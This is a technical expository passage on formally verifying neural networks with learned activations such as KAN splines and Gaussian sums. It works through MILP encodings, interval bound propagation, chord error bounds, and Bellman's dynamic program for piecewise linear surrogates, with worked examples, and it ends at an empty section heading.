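# Piecewise linear surrogates with error bounds for learned activations in mixed-integer neural network verification

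## Why learned activations must be approximated before mixed-integer verification

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required for every input in a given set. Testing cannot prove this because it covers only finitely many inputs, while even a small set, such as all slightly altered copies of one photograph, can contain infinitely many. In *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) trace the field to aviation research in the early 2000s and to the later discovery of adversarial attacks, small targeted changes to an input that drastically alter the output. For instance, a few black and white stickers can lead an image classifier to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

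In a feedforward network, each node usually computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and applies a function, the activation, to that sum. The sums are linear and easy to reason about, so the difficulty lies in the activations. One established approach writes the whole network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimization problem with a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables restricted to integers, and passes it to a general-purpose solver. This is exact when every activation consists of straight pieces, but a MILP cannot directly express a curve, and some newer networks contain thousands of different curves, each shaped by training. The remedy is to replace each curve with a surrogate, a continuous function made of straight segments, and to prove how far the surrogate can lie from the original.

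### Range verification

*Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues, 2026) defines range verification for a network $f$ with one output and a box of inputs as finding numbers $\alpha \le \beta$ such that $f(x)$ lies in $[\alpha, \beta]$ for every $x$ in the box. The interval from minus infinity to infinity always qualifies, so the aim is to find the tightest provable interval.

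A small network from Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, makes this concrete. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between $-2$ and $2$, and two hidden nodes:

$$a = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad b = \max(0,\; -x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = -a - b.$$

The property to prove is $y > -5$. It holds here because $y = -|x_1 + x_2|$ has an exact range of $[-4, 0]$. An interval of $[-4.5, 0]$ would also prove the property. An interval of $[-8, 0]$ would be correct but too wide to prove it.

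Adding one linear step often turns other claims about a network into claims about the range of its output. In robustness verification, for example, a classifier gives each class a score, and an image $\hat{x}$ belongs to class $i$. To show that no image within distance $\epsilon$ of $\hat{x}$ scores higher for class $k$ than for class $i$, Huchette and colleagues maximize the difference $f(x)_k - f(x)_i$ over all images within that distance. This difference is the output of the original network with one more linear node at the end. If the upper end of its range is negative, class $i$ scores higher than class $k$ on all of these images. With ten classes, nine such ranges establish that the label cannot change within distance $\epsilon$.

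For a network that steers a machine, the simplest safety claim is that the command stays between $a$ and $b$ for every sensor reading in a given box. When the network chooses among several manoeuvres by comparing scores, the quantity to bound is again the difference between two scores. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a family of networks that issue navigation advice to unmanned aircraft to avoid collisions. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), the verifier Reluplex needed several hours to check them, and more than two days in one case. A claim about where the machine will be after its next move bounds the next state, so the constraints must also describe the machine's motion in linear or piecewise linear form.

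### How a solver handles straight pieces

The function $\max(0, z)$ in the example is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the most common activation in current use. It has two phases, flat at zero for negative $z$ and equal to $z$ otherwise. A binary variable $w$, which may be only 0 or 1, records the phase. Suppose that $z$ is known to lie between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$. Then four linear inequalities reproduce $t = \max(0, z)$ exactly:

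$$t \ge 0, \qquad t \ge z, \qquad t \le u\,w, \qquad t \le z - l\,(1 - w).$$

Setting $w = 0$ forces $t = 0$ and, through the second inequality, $z \le 0$. Setting $w = 1$ forces $t = z$ and $z \ge 0$. The numbers $l$ and $u$ are big-M constants, which let $w$ switch constraints on or off. If the program includes one such group of constraints per node and the weighted sums as equations, its solutions correspond exactly to the network's computations, so minimizing and maximizing $y$ gives the exact range.

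A network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ combinations of phases, and exact verification is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. Solvers use the LP relaxation to avoid checking every combination. This relaxation is the same program with $w$ allowed to take any value between 0 and 1, and it is quick to solve. It admits every solution of the original program and usually some false ones, so its maximum is at least the true maximum and its minimum is at most the true minimum. For one ReLU, the false solutions fill a triangle above the function, bounded by the straight line from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$.

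Let $s = x_1 + x_2$, with the same inputs as before, and consider a different output:

$$y = \max(0, s) - 2\max(0, s - 2).$$

As $s$ increases from $-4$ to $4$, this output stays at 0, rises to 2 at $s = 2$, and returns to 0. The relaxation gives an upper bound of 3, because at $s = 2$ the triangle allows the first ReLU to output 3 instead of its true value of 2. The relaxation alone therefore cannot prove the property $y \le 2.5$. Branch-and-bound splits the problem on the first ReLU's binary variable $w$, which adds two linear programs. With $w = 0$, the sum $s$ is at most 0 and $y$ cannot exceed 0. With $w = 1$, the first ReLU equals $s$ exactly, and the relaxed maximum drops to 2. Both maxima are below 2.5, so the property holds.

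On larger problems the solver repeats this splitting many times. It keeps the best value found by an actual solution, discards each subproblem whose relaxed bound cannot improve on that value, and stops when the best value and the relaxed bound are nearly equal. The relaxed bound proves an upper limit on the output, while the best solution shows only that the output can get at least that high. Huchette and colleagues caution that the standard relaxation of a ReLU with several inputs can be arbitrarily loose, and a loose relaxation requires more splitting.

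### Curves, fixed and learned

A MILP cannot represent a curved activation exactly. Once a solver fixes the binary variables, only linear inequalities remain, and the input-output pairs that satisfy them form a convex region with straight sides. A region that lies entirely on the activation's graph must be a point or a straight segment. The binary variables have finitely many settings, so they can produce only finitely many points and segments, which cannot make up a graph that bends throughout. A verifier that uses only linear constraints must therefore approximate the activation. The alternative is a solver for nonlinear constraints, and Huchette and colleagues note that Kolmogorov-Arnold networks may need one.

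*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* credits the first formal verification method for neural networks to Pulina and Tacchella, who approximated the sigmoid activation, the S-shaped curve $1/(1 + e^{-z})$. They divided the sigmoid's input into intervals and replaced the curve with linear constraints on each. Their test network had three hidden neurons, and making the approximation ten times more precise made the encoding a hundred times larger.

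Sigmoid, tanh and GELU are fixed activations, meaning the designer picks one before training and every node applies the same function. An engineer can therefore design one approximation, bound its error once and reuse it at every node. Schwartz and colleagues report that piecewise linear approximations with up to five pieces fit sigmoid and tanh well. They also report that most verifiers since Pulina and Tacchella either accept only piecewise linear activations or rely on a ready-made approximation of this kind.

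A learned activation removes that economy. Its shape depends on coefficients that training adjusts, separately for each unit, where a unit is one scalar function of one scalar input inside the network. The most common form is the B-spline, a curve built from polynomial segments that join smoothly at fixed grid points. In practice it is a weighted sum of local basis functions, each nonzero on only a few neighbouring grid cells, and training sets the weights. (A spline of degree one already consists of straight segments and needs no surrogate. The trouble starts at degree two.) A second form adds up Gaussian bumps,

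$$\psi(z) = \sum_k c_k \exp\!\left(-\frac{(z - \mu_k)^2}{h^2}\right),$$

with centres $\mu_k$, a width $h$ and trained weights $c_k$, some of which may be negative. Padé fractions divide one polynomial by another and train the coefficients of both. These need some care, since a denominator that reaches zero inside the interval of interest can send the function to infinity, and no surrogate then has a finite error. The method of Schwartz and colleagues rules such cases out by requiring each unit to be continuous and differentiable, with computable bounds on its slope.

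Deep spline networks keep the ordinary layout and place learned splines where the fixed activation would stand. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) change the layout as well. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *KAN*, put a learned function on every edge between two layers and leave the nodes nothing to do but add. If $x_{l,i}$ is the value at node $i$ of layer $l$, which has $n_l$ nodes, then the value at node $j$ of the next layer is

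$$x_{l+1,\,j} = \sum_{i=1}^{n_l} \varphi_{l,j,i}\big(x_{l,i}\big).$$

Each $\varphi_{l,j,i}$ is a separate unit with its own coefficients. An ordinary network would have a single weight on that edge and would apply its fixed activation after summing the weighted inputs.

Two layers of sizes $n_l$ and $n_{l+1}$ have $n_l \times n_{l+1}$ curves between them, so the number of surrogates grows fast. A weather-forecasting KAN tested by Schwartz and colleagues has 168 inputs, 16 hidden nodes and 6 outputs, which makes 2,784 curves with about eight trained parameters each. That is too many to approximate by hand, and an approximation that fits one curve well may fit the next poorly, since one may rise steadily, like a sigmoid, while another oscillates.

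### Finding the interval of each unit

Before fitting starts, the verifier needs each unit's pre-activation interval, which is proven to contain every input the unit can receive. The method that takes the least computation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer.

Suppose a unit receives $z = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1$, with $x_1$ in $[0, 1]$ and $x_2$ in $[-1, 2]$. IBP computes the lower limit from the smallest $x_1$, because its weight is positive, and the largest $x_2$, because its weight is negative. This gives $0 - 6 + 1 = -5$. The opposite choices give the upper limit, $2 + 3 + 1 = 6$, so the pre-activation interval is $[-5, 6]$.

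The next step is to bound the unit's output. For an increasing function such as the sigmoid, the values at $-5$ and $6$ are the bounds. These endpoint values are badly wrong for a single Gaussian bump $\exp(-z^2)$, because both are almost zero while the function reaches 1 at $z = 0$. A learned activation can have several peaks and dips, and the bounds must enclose all of them. A safe shortcut for a sum of bumps is to bound each term separately and add the limits. In a KAN, the interval at a node is the sum of the output intervals of the units leading to it, and this becomes the pre-activation interval of every unit on the outgoing edges.

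IBP ignores how values depend on each other, which makes it fast but loose. In the network of Bunel and colleagues, $a$ and $b$ each range over $[0, 4]$, so IBP gives $[-8, 0]$ for $y$, even though $y = -8$ would require $x_1 + x_2$ to equal both 4 and $-4$. IBP alone cannot prove $y > -5$, but a MILP that takes its big-M constants from the same intervals can. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) starts from interval arithmetic and then tightens the bounds by minimizing and maximizing each node's value in a linear program, which requires two extra programs per node. Schwartz and colleagues use IBP alone.

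The intervals have to come before the fit because an error bound is only meaningful over a stated domain. For example, no finite set of linear pieces stays close to a cubic polynomial everywhere, because the cubic eventually diverges from any straight line. If the interval is too wide, the fit uses pieces on inputs that never occur. An interval that is too narrow is worse because some inputs that do occur fall outside it. The error bound does not apply to those inputs, so the result is no longer a proof.

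The grid of a trained spline cannot replace this calculation, because it is fitted to the training data. Liu and colleagues begin with grids on $[-1, 1]$ and stretch them during training to cover the values the units receive, for instance to $[-3, 3]$. An input from the set under verification may push a unit's value outside that range.

Intervals computed for a large input box remain valid for every smaller box inside it, so one set of surrogates can be reused for many questions about the same network. However, a fit made only for a smaller box could reach the same accuracy with fewer pieces.

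### Sound and complete

A verifier returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown" for a given property. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives the usual definitions of soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if it returns "holds" only for properties that hold. It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and returns "violated" only for properties that are violated.

For ReLU networks, the MILP approach is sound and complete in theory. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* notes that the soundness of complete methods typically refers to exact real arithmetic and ignores computer rounding errors. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that completeness depends on whether linear arithmetic can encode every function in the network, so the method is no longer complete when activations are curved. A surrogate with a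 correct error bound keeps the proofs valid, but the model then allows outputs that the original network cannot produce, so a counterexample may be spurious.

The definitions of soundness and completeness need checking in each paper, because they vary and are sometimes swapped. Bunel and colleagues call an algorithm unsound if it can only show that some false properties are false, as an adversarial attack does. The online guide *Soundness and Completeness* calls the same attacks "sound for bug-finding" because any bug they find is real. Software testers also use the word this way, and the tool in *Engineering a Formally Verified Automated Bug Finder* (2023) is sound in the sense that the bugs it reports are genuine. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* places that guarantee under completeness. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*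 (2024) applies soundness to both proofs and counterexamples, and defines completeness as giving an answer in finite time.

In the verifier's sense, which is the one to use for a safety claim, a method is sound if everything it reports as proven is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Defining these terms by false positives does not help much either, because papers use "positive" differently. *FAME* (2026) equates soundness with having no false positives, whereas the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) attributes their absence to completeness. They differ only in whether a "positive" is a certificate or an alarm.

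### The working chain

Verifying a network with learned activations begins with interval bound propagation (IBP) or a tighter method, which uses the input set to compute a pre-activation interval for every unit. A fitting algorithm then chooses the breakpoints of a piecewise linear surrogate on each interval. A separate argument establishes a local error bound $e$ on the gap between the unit and its surrogate. This bound holds at every point of the interval, not only at the points the algorithm sampled. The encoding turns each surrogate into linear constraints with binary variables and adds an error variable between $-e$ and $e$ to its output, so the values the program allows always include the unit's true output. Finally, the solver minimizes and maximizes the network's output. If its proven lower and upper bounds both lie within the required limits, the property holds for the original network.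 If they do not, the network may violate the property, or the surrogates may be too coarse to prove it.

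## Fitting straight pieces to one learned activation

More pieces bring a surrogate closer to its curve $\psi$, but they also add binary variables to the MILP. A fitting algorithm therefore has to minimize either the error for a given number of pieces or the number of pieces for a given error.

### Breakpoints, values and end slopes

Schwartz and colleagues describe a continuous surrogate with $k \ge 2$ pieces by $k-1$ breakpoints $(z_1, y_1), \ldots, (z_{k-1}, y_{k-1})$, ordered from left to right, and two end slopes $m_0$ and $m_{k-1}$. Between two neighbouring breakpoints the surrogate follows the segment that joins them:

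$$\widehat\psi(z) = y_i + m_i\,(z - z_i), \qquad m_i = \frac{y_{i+1} - y_i}{z_{i+1} - z_i}, \qquad z_i \le z \le z_{i+1}.$$

The surrogate has slope $m_0$ to the left of $z_1$ and slope $m_{k-1}$ to the right of $z_{k-1}$. For example, the single breakpoint $(0, 0)$ with end slopes $-1$ and $1$ gives $|z|$, a two-piece surrogate for $\psi(z) = z^2$ on $[-1, 1]$. The gap $|z| - z^2$ is largest at $z = \pm\tfrac12$, where it equals $\tfrac14$.

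A $k$-piece surrogate has $2k$ free numbers: $k-1$ positions, $k-1$ values and two slopes. Schwartz and colleagues remove about half of this freedom by pinning the breakpoints to the curve, so that $y_i = \psi(z_i)$, and by running the outer pieces to the curve's values at the two ends of the interval. Every piece is then a chord of the curve, and only the $k-1$ positions remain to be chosen. (Some authors also count the two ends of the interval as breakpoints, so six breakpoints in their tables mean five pieces.)

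### The error of a chord

Let a piece run from $a$ to $b = a + h$, and let $p$ be the chord that meets the curve at both ends. Pick any point $z$ strictly between them and define

$$g(t) = \psi(t) - p(t) - C\,(t-a)(t-b),$$

with the constant $C$ chosen so that $g(z) = 0$. Then $g$ is zero at $a$, $z$ and $b$. By Rolle's theorem, a smooth function has zero slope somewhere between any two of its zeros, so $g'$ is zero at two points at least, and $g''$ is zero at some point $\xi$ between those. The chord is straight and has no second derivative, so $g''(\xi) = \psi''(\xi) - 2C = 0$. Substituting $C = \psi''(\xi)/2$ into $g(z) = 0$ gives

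$$\psi(z) - p(z) = \tfrac12\,\psi''(\xi)\,(z-a)(z-b).$$

The product $(z-a)(b-z)$ is largest at the midpoint, where it equals $h^2/4$. The chord error bound follows:

$$\max_{a \le z \le b} |\psi(z) - p(z)| \;\le\; \frac{h^2}{8}\,\max_{a \le z \le b}|\psi''(z)|.$$

Sums of Gaussian bumps and cubic splines are smooth enough for this argument. A quadratic spline's second derivative jumps at its grid points, but the bound still holds with the largest value of $|\psi''|$ on either side of the jumps. For a sum of bumps, $|\psi''|$ is easy to bound, because each bump contributes at most $2|c_k|$ divided by the square of its width.

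If $k$ equal pieces cover an interval of width $W$, each has length $W/k$ and the error is at most $W^2 \max|\psi''|/(8k^2)$, so doubling the number of pieces cuts the bound to a quarter. Tabulated errors follow this rule closely. *Optimal Piecewise Linear Approximations for Sigmoid, Tanh, Probability Density and Cumulative Distribution* (Warwicker and Rebennack, 2026) lists a best error of about 0.0075 for tanh on $[-4, 4]$ with nine pieces and about 0.0018 with nineteen. The error shrinks by a factor of 4.2, compared with $(19/9)^2 \approx 4.5$ for the bound.

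The rule also shows why oscillating curves need so many pieces. The second derivative grows with the square of the frequency, so the number of pieces grows in proportion to the frequency. For example, Schwartz and colleagues test the Bessel function $J_0(20x)$, which oscillates several times on $[0, 1]$. Its second derivative reaches 200 in size at $x = 0$, compared with $\tfrac12$ for $J_0(x)$. For an error of 0.01 on $[0, 1]$, the chord bound gives 50 equal pieces for $J_0(20x)$ and 3 for $J_0(x)$.

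### What pinning to the curve costs

For $\psi(z) = z^2$ on $[-1, 1]$ the second derivative is 2 everywhere. With $k$ equal chords, $h = 2/k$ and the bound is

$$\frac{(2/k)^2 \cdot 2}{8} = \frac{1}{k^2},$$

which the surrogate actually reaches at the midpoint of every piece. All of this error lies on one side, since a chord of a convex curve never falls below it. Lowering the whole surrogate by $1/(2k^2)$ leaves it too low by $1/(2k^2)$ at the breakpoints and too high by $1/(2k^2)$ at the midpoints. The pieces are the same and the error has halved. To reach an error of 0.02, the pinned surrogate needs eight pieces and the lowered one needs five.

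No other $k$-piece surrogate has a smaller maximum error on this curve. At least one piece must cover an interval of length $2/k$ or more. The best straight line for $z^2$ on an interval of length $h$ is the chord lowered by half its maximum error, which gives a maximum error of $h^2/8$. For $h = 2/k$, this is again $1/(2k^2)$.

Pinning at most doubles the error, whatever the shape of the curve. Suppose the best unpinned surrogate has error $\delta$, and its breakpoints and two ends are moved vertically onto the curve. None of them moves by more than $\delta$, so no point between them does either, and the new error is at most $2\delta$. For convex and concave curves the factor is exactly two. Rebennack and Kallrath (2015), in *Continuous Piecewise Linear Delta-Approximations for Univariate Functions*, prove that raising a best surrogate with error $\delta$ by $\delta$ gives a best overestimator,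 a surrogate that never falls below the curve, with error $2\delta$ and the same number of breakpoints. On a convex curve, chords are the tightest overestimators, so the best chords also have error $2\delta$. By the square law, offsetting a doubled error takes about 41 percent more pieces.

A learned activation usually has both convex and concave stretches. Lowering the whole surrogate then reduces the error on the convex stretches but increases it on the concave ones, so each breakpoint needs its own shift. Rebennack and Kallrath therefore give every breakpoint a shift variable between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. A simpler but partial fix is to measure the farthest a finished surrogate rises above the curve, $E^+$, and the farthest it falls below, $E^-$, and then lower it by $(E^+ - E^-)/2$. This reduces the maximum error from the larger of the two to their average and changes only one constant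 in the MILP.

In return, pinning makes the error of a chord depend only on where its two ends lie, so an algorithm can evaluate each possible piece separately.

### Why breakpoints crowd where the curve bends

Suppose two neighbouring chords on a convex curve have maximum errors of 0.3 and 0.1. Moving their shared breakpoint into the first piece shortens that piece and lengthens the second, so the larger error falls and the smaller one rises until they are equal. As long as some piece has a smaller error than its neighbour, such moves can still reduce the largest error. *Optimal breakpoint selection method for piecewise linear approximation* (Liu, 2024) uses this idea to prove that, for convex and concave curves with breakpoints on the curve, the best placement is the only one that gives every piece the same maximum error. Its algorithm starts from any set of breakpoints, moves each in turn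 to the best position between its two neighbours, and repeats until none of them moves noticeably.

For the logarithm, the best breakpoint between $a$ and $b$ is $\sqrt{ab}$. Four pieces on $[1, 16]$ should therefore meet at 2, 4 and 8, which gives each an error of about 0.06. Equal spacing puts the breakpoints at 4.75, 8.5 and 12.25, and the first piece has an error of about 0.29 because it covers the part of the interval where the logarithm curves most.

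The chord bound turns equal errors into a rule for spacing. A short piece with error $e$ has length of roughly $\sqrt{8e/|\psi''|}$, so where the curvature is 100 times higher, the pieces should be a tenth as long. Adding up the pieces along the interval gives an estimate of the number required:

$$k \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{8e}} \int \sqrt{|\psi''(z)|}\; dz.$$

Takazawa (2023), in *Precomputable Trade-off Between Error and Breakpoints in Piecewise Linearization for First-Order Loss*, found a matching pattern in inventory planning, where the curves give quantities such as the expected shortage when a shop orders $s$ units and demand is random. In many cases the smallest number of breakpoints was close to $\sqrt{W/(8e)}$. The width $W$ appears under the square root because the curvature of such a curve is the probability density of demand, whose total cannot exceed 1. The integral is largest,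 at $\sqrt{W}$, when that total is spread evenly over the interval. A learned activation has no such limit on its total curvature.

Warwicker and Rebennack compare equally spaced breakpoints with the best placement for several standard curves. Two of the curves are bumps, so they resemble a learned activation more than the sigmoid does. The errors below are rounded as in their tables.

| Curve and interval | Pieces | Equal spacing | Best placement |
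|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, $[-7, 7]$ | 5 | 0.0502 | 0.0108 |
| | 11 | 0.0188 | 0.00244 |
| Normal density, $[-3.5, 3.5]$ | 5 | 0.0867 | 0.0108 |
| | 11 | 0.0197 | 0.00258 |
| Log-normal density, $(0, 13.5]$ | 5 | 0.646 | 0.0311 |
| | 11 | 0.568 | 0.00608 |

The log-normal density rises to about 0.66 near $z = 0.37$ and falls slowly, so the first of five equal pieces, 2.7 units long, passes under almost the whole peak. Eleven equal pieces still miss most of the peak. For the normal density, the error depends heavily on where the equally spaced breakpoints happen to fall. Four equal pieces give an error of 0.0425, half that of five, because with four pieces a breakpoint falls exactly on the peak, while with five the peak lies midway between two breakpoints.

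The best placements in this comparison also allow breakpoints to lie off the curve, which accounts for at most a factor of two in the error reduction. For the normal density with five pieces, a surrogate with well-chosen breakpoints on the curve would have an error of at most 0.0216, so placement alone reduces the error at least fourfold.

### Bellman's dynamic program

Liu's proof covers only convex and concave curves. For a curve of any shape, Schwartz and colleagues use a dynamic program that goes back to Richard Bellman (1961) and Bellman and Roth (1969). It restricts the breakpoints to a finite grid and finds the best pinned surrogate on that grid.

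The grid divides the pre-activation interval, which Schwartz and colleagues write as $[-L, L]$, into $j_{\max}$ equal steps of width $\Delta = 2L/j_{\max}$. Its points are $n(j) = -L + j\Delta$ for $j = 0, 1, \ldots, j_{\max}$. Their experiments use 1,000 points per unit. Trying every combination of breakpoints would be impractical even for one unit, since five pieces need four breakpoints and there are about 41 billion ways to choose them from the 998 interior points.

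The basic quantity is the single-piece error, $\mathrm{sPE}(p, j)$, which the program computes as the largest distance between the curve and the chord from $n(p)$ to $n(j)$ over all grid points in between.

Next, let $V(p, j, q)$ be the smallest achievable error on the stretch from $n(p)$ to the right end of the interval with at most $q$ pieces, when the first of these pieces starts at $n(p)$ and ends at $n(j)$ or later. At each $j$ there are two options. The first piece can end at $n(j)$, which leaves $q - 1$ pieces for the rest, or it can go on to the next grid point. This gives the recursion

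$$V(p,j,q) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if } q \le 0,\\[2pt] \mathrm{sPE}(p, j_{\max}) & \text{if } q \ge 1 \text{ and } j = j_{\max},\\[2pt] \min\big\{\max\big(\mathrm{sPE}(p,j),\, V(j,j+1,q-1)\big),\; V(p,j+1,q)\big\} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The inner maximum appears because a surrogate's error is the error of its worst piece. The recursion can treat the remaining stretch separately because pinning fixes the surrogate's value at $n(j)$. Without pinning, the best continuation would also depend on the value at which the previous piece ended, so the table would need another dimension.

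A program must check the case $q \le 0$ first. Schwartz and colleagues list the end-of-interval case before it, and a program that follows their order accepts a final piece over the last grid step even when the budget has no pieces left.

The earlier example, $\psi(z) = z^2$ on $[-1, 1]$, can be worked through by hand on a grid of five points, $-1, -\tfrac12, 0, \tfrac12, 1$, where $\psi$ has values $1, \tfrac14, 0, \tfrac14, 1$. A chord over one grid step has no grid points between its endpoints, so its single-piece error is 0. The error is $\tfrac14$ for a chord over two steps, $\tfrac12$ over three, and 1 over all four.

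With a budget of two pieces, the program computes $V(0, 1, 2)$ by comparing the possible ends of the first piece:

- At $-\tfrac12$, the first piece has error 0 and the remaining piece covers three steps, so the larger error is $\tfrac12$.
- At $0$, both pieces cover two steps, and the larger error is $\tfrac14$.
- At $\tfrac12$, the first piece covers three steps, and the larger error is $\tfrac12$.
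- At $1$, one piece covers everything, with error 1.

The minimum is $\tfrac14$, with the breakpoint at 0, so the program returns the surrogate $|z|$.

With three pieces, the first can end at $-\tfrac12$ with zero error, but one of the other two must then cover at least two of the remaining three steps, so the error is again $\tfrac14$. Ending the first piece elsewhere does not help, because three pieces cannot cover four steps with one step each. With four pieces, each step has its own chord, and the program returns an error of 0.

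| Pieces | Error at the grid points | True error of that surrogate | Best pinned surrogate, any positions | Best surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.031 |

The fit in the third row is worse because the coarse grid has no points near the ideal breakpoints at $\pm\tfrac13$. The reported error in the last row is not a valid bound, because the surrogate differs from the curve by $\tfrac1{16}$ halfway between grid points. A finer grid reduces both problems, but a proof still needs a correction for the error between grid points.

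The running time is $O(j_{\max}^3 k)$, because there are at most $j_{\max}^2 k$ combinations of $p$, $j$ and $q$, and computing a single-piece error takes up to $j_{\max}$ steps. This bound assumes that the program recomputes $\mathrm{sPE}(p, j)$ for every $q$. Storing the value for each pair $(p, j)$ reduces the running time to $O(j_{\max}^3 + j_{\max}^2 k)$, but doubling the number of grid points still multiplies the time spent on single-piece errors by eight. The units are independent at this stage, so separate processors can handle them.

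The first two columns of the small table above form what Schwartz and colleagues call a trade-off table. For each number of pieces up to a limit $k_{\max}$, it stores the smallest error found and the breakpoints that achieve it. The default limit in their experiments is 16. The error never rises as pieces are added, because the recursion allows *at most* $q$ pieces. With one such table per unit, a later step can decide which units should get more pieces.

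One run can fill the whole trade-off table, but only if the program works from the right end of the interval and computes every entry for every $q$. A run that starts from $V(0, 1, k_{\max})$ and stores only the values it needs never computes $V(0, 1, q)$ for a smaller $q$, because the budget drops only when a piece ends, and the next piece starts to the right of $n(0)$. Schwartz and colleagues describe this second kind of run and incorrectly expect the stored values to include those for the smaller budgets.

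### The fewest pieces for a given error

A user may prefer to fix the error and minimize the number of pieces. That number is in the first row of the trade-off table whose error, corrected for the gaps between grid points, is small enough. It is the minimum for pinned breakpoints on that grid, and an unrestricted surrogate may need fewer pieces.

Rebennack and Kallrath attack the unrestricted problem directly. They call a continuous piecewise linear function $\ell$ a $\delta$-approximator of $f$ on an interval $D$ if

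$$\max_{x \in D} |\ell(x) - f(x)| \le \delta,$$

and look for one with the fewest breakpoints. The difficulty is that this condition applies at infinitely many points. Checking it for a given $\ell$ already means finding the global maximum of the gap, which they show to be NP-hard for arbitrary continuous functions. Their method imposes the condition at finitely many points, solves the resulting optimization problem for the positions and shifts of the breakpoints, and then searches the whole interval for the largest gap. If that gap is at most $\delta$, the surrogate is valid and has the proven minimum number of breakpoints. Otherwise the number found is still a lower limit, because the finite problem had fewer conditions to meet, and the method repeats with more points. On their ten test functions, this took up to ten times fewer breakpoints than equal spacing.

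The optimization problems in that loop are non-convex and become slow to solve as breakpoints are added. Warwicker and Rebennack (2024), in *Efficient continuous piecewise linear regression for linearising univariate non-linear functions*, keep the loop but fit the sampled points with an algorithm whose running time grows linearly with the number of points. The algorithm aims for an error 20 percent below the permitted one, to allow for larger errors between the samples. In their 2026 article, they report a speedup of more than 100,000 times over earlier methods. Duguet, Ngueveu and Lamothe (2026), in *On the Minimum Number of Linear Pieces Required to Approximate Nonlinear Functions*, describe the speedup more cautiously as at least an order of magnitude.

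In corridor methods, the task is to cross the band between the curves $\psi - \delta$ and $\psi + \delta$ from left to right with as few straight pieces as possible. If the surrogate may jump between pieces, it is enough to choose them one at a time, extending each as far right as the band allows. Ending a piece early never reduces the number of later pieces, because any part of a stretch that fits one line also fits that line. In *LinA*, Codsi, Ngueveu and Gendron (2025) solve this version in what they call quasi-logarithmic time. According to Duguet and colleagues, LinA finds the end of a piece by bisection where the band's edges stay convex or stay concave, and uses slower data fitting only around inflection points. It solved all of its benchmark problems in negligible time.

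The surrogates in this kind of verification are continuous, so the minimum number of pieces with jumps allowed is a lower bound on the number they need. For $z^2$ the two numbers are equal, since the argument for $1/(2k^2)$ doesn't depend on continuity.

Duguet and colleagues prove lower limits of this sort by finding $m$ points of which no two can share a piece, which shows that every surrogate needs at least $m$ pieces. Their example is the band between $x^2$ and $x^2 + \tfrac12$ on $[-1, 1]$, where $\delta = \tfrac14$. A single line can stay inside this band for a length of at most $\sqrt{8\delta} \approx 1.41$. The points $-\tfrac14$ and 1 can therefore share a piece, but $-\tfrac12$ and 1 are too far apart, so at least two pieces are necessary. Two are also enough to cover the interval.

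### Components with two inputs

A KAN contains only functions of one input, but the equations around a network often include functions of more than one. For example, a vehicle's sideways motion depends on its speed multiplied by the sine of its heading. The pieces of a surrogate for such a function are flat polygons over a two-dimensional region. These polygons have no left-to-right order, so neither the dynamic program nor the farthest-reach argument applies. Duguet and colleagues report that no exact method exists for the general case.

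Heuristics find surrogates but do not prove that they use the fewest pieces. In a companion paper on functions of two variables, Rebennack and Kallrath cover the region with triangles and subdivide them until the error is small enough. A later approach covers the region one polygon at a time, making each as large as possible. For the product $xy$ on $[2, 8] \times [2, 4]$ with an error of 0.05, Duguet and colleagues report 94 pieces for the triangles and 49 for the polygons.

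Their new contribution is a set of lower limits on the number of pieces, which were missing until September 2026. They sample points from the region, identify groups of points that no single flat piece can cover, and colour the points so that no such group has only one colour. The minimum number of colours required is a lower limit on the number of pieces. In 45 standard test cases (nine functions at five error levels each), the lower limit equalled the number of pieces in the best known surrogate in 16 cases and was one piece below it in another 7. Most of the solved cases need six pieces or fewer. For $xy$ with an error of 0.05, the minimum number of pieces is between 13 and 49. For $x \sin y$, the vehicle example, it is between 11 and 27 at the same error.

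A sum of one-input functions needs fewer pieces when each term is approximated separately than when the sum is approximated as a surface. The best known surrogate for $x^2 + y^2$ on $[0.5, 7.5] \times [0.5, 3.5]$ with an error of 0.1 has 55 pieces, the same number as a grid with 11 pieces in one direction and 5 in the other. A MILP that keeps the two squares as separate units and adds their outputs needs only $11 + 5 = 16$ pieces for the same accuracy.

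Products can benefit too, because $xy = \tfrac14\big[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\big]$. On the region above, $x + y$ and $x - y$ each range over an interval of width 8, and nine pieces approximate each square to within 0.099. The approximation therefore uses 18 one-input pieces in total, and the error in the product is at most $(0.099 + 0.099)/4 < 0.05$.

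## Proving the error bound between sample points

Bellman's dynamic program measures the error only at the grid points, so the value it returns is a lower bound on the true error. For example, $\psi(z) = \sin(500\pi z)$ is zero at every multiple of 0.002. On $[-1, 1]$ with a grid step of $\Delta = 0.002$, the program therefore returns a flat line and an error of 0. Halfway between grid points the function reaches $1$ or $-1$, so the true error is 1.

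A spline with ten grid cells cannot oscillate this fast, but a sum of Gaussian bumps can contain a narrow spike. If a bump has width $h = 0.0005$ and its centre lies midway between two grid points, its value at both points is $\exp(-4)$ times its height, or less than 2 percent. The proof also needs a limit on how fast the curve can change, because an even narrower bump could fit between the points of a denser grid.

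### A correction from the slope

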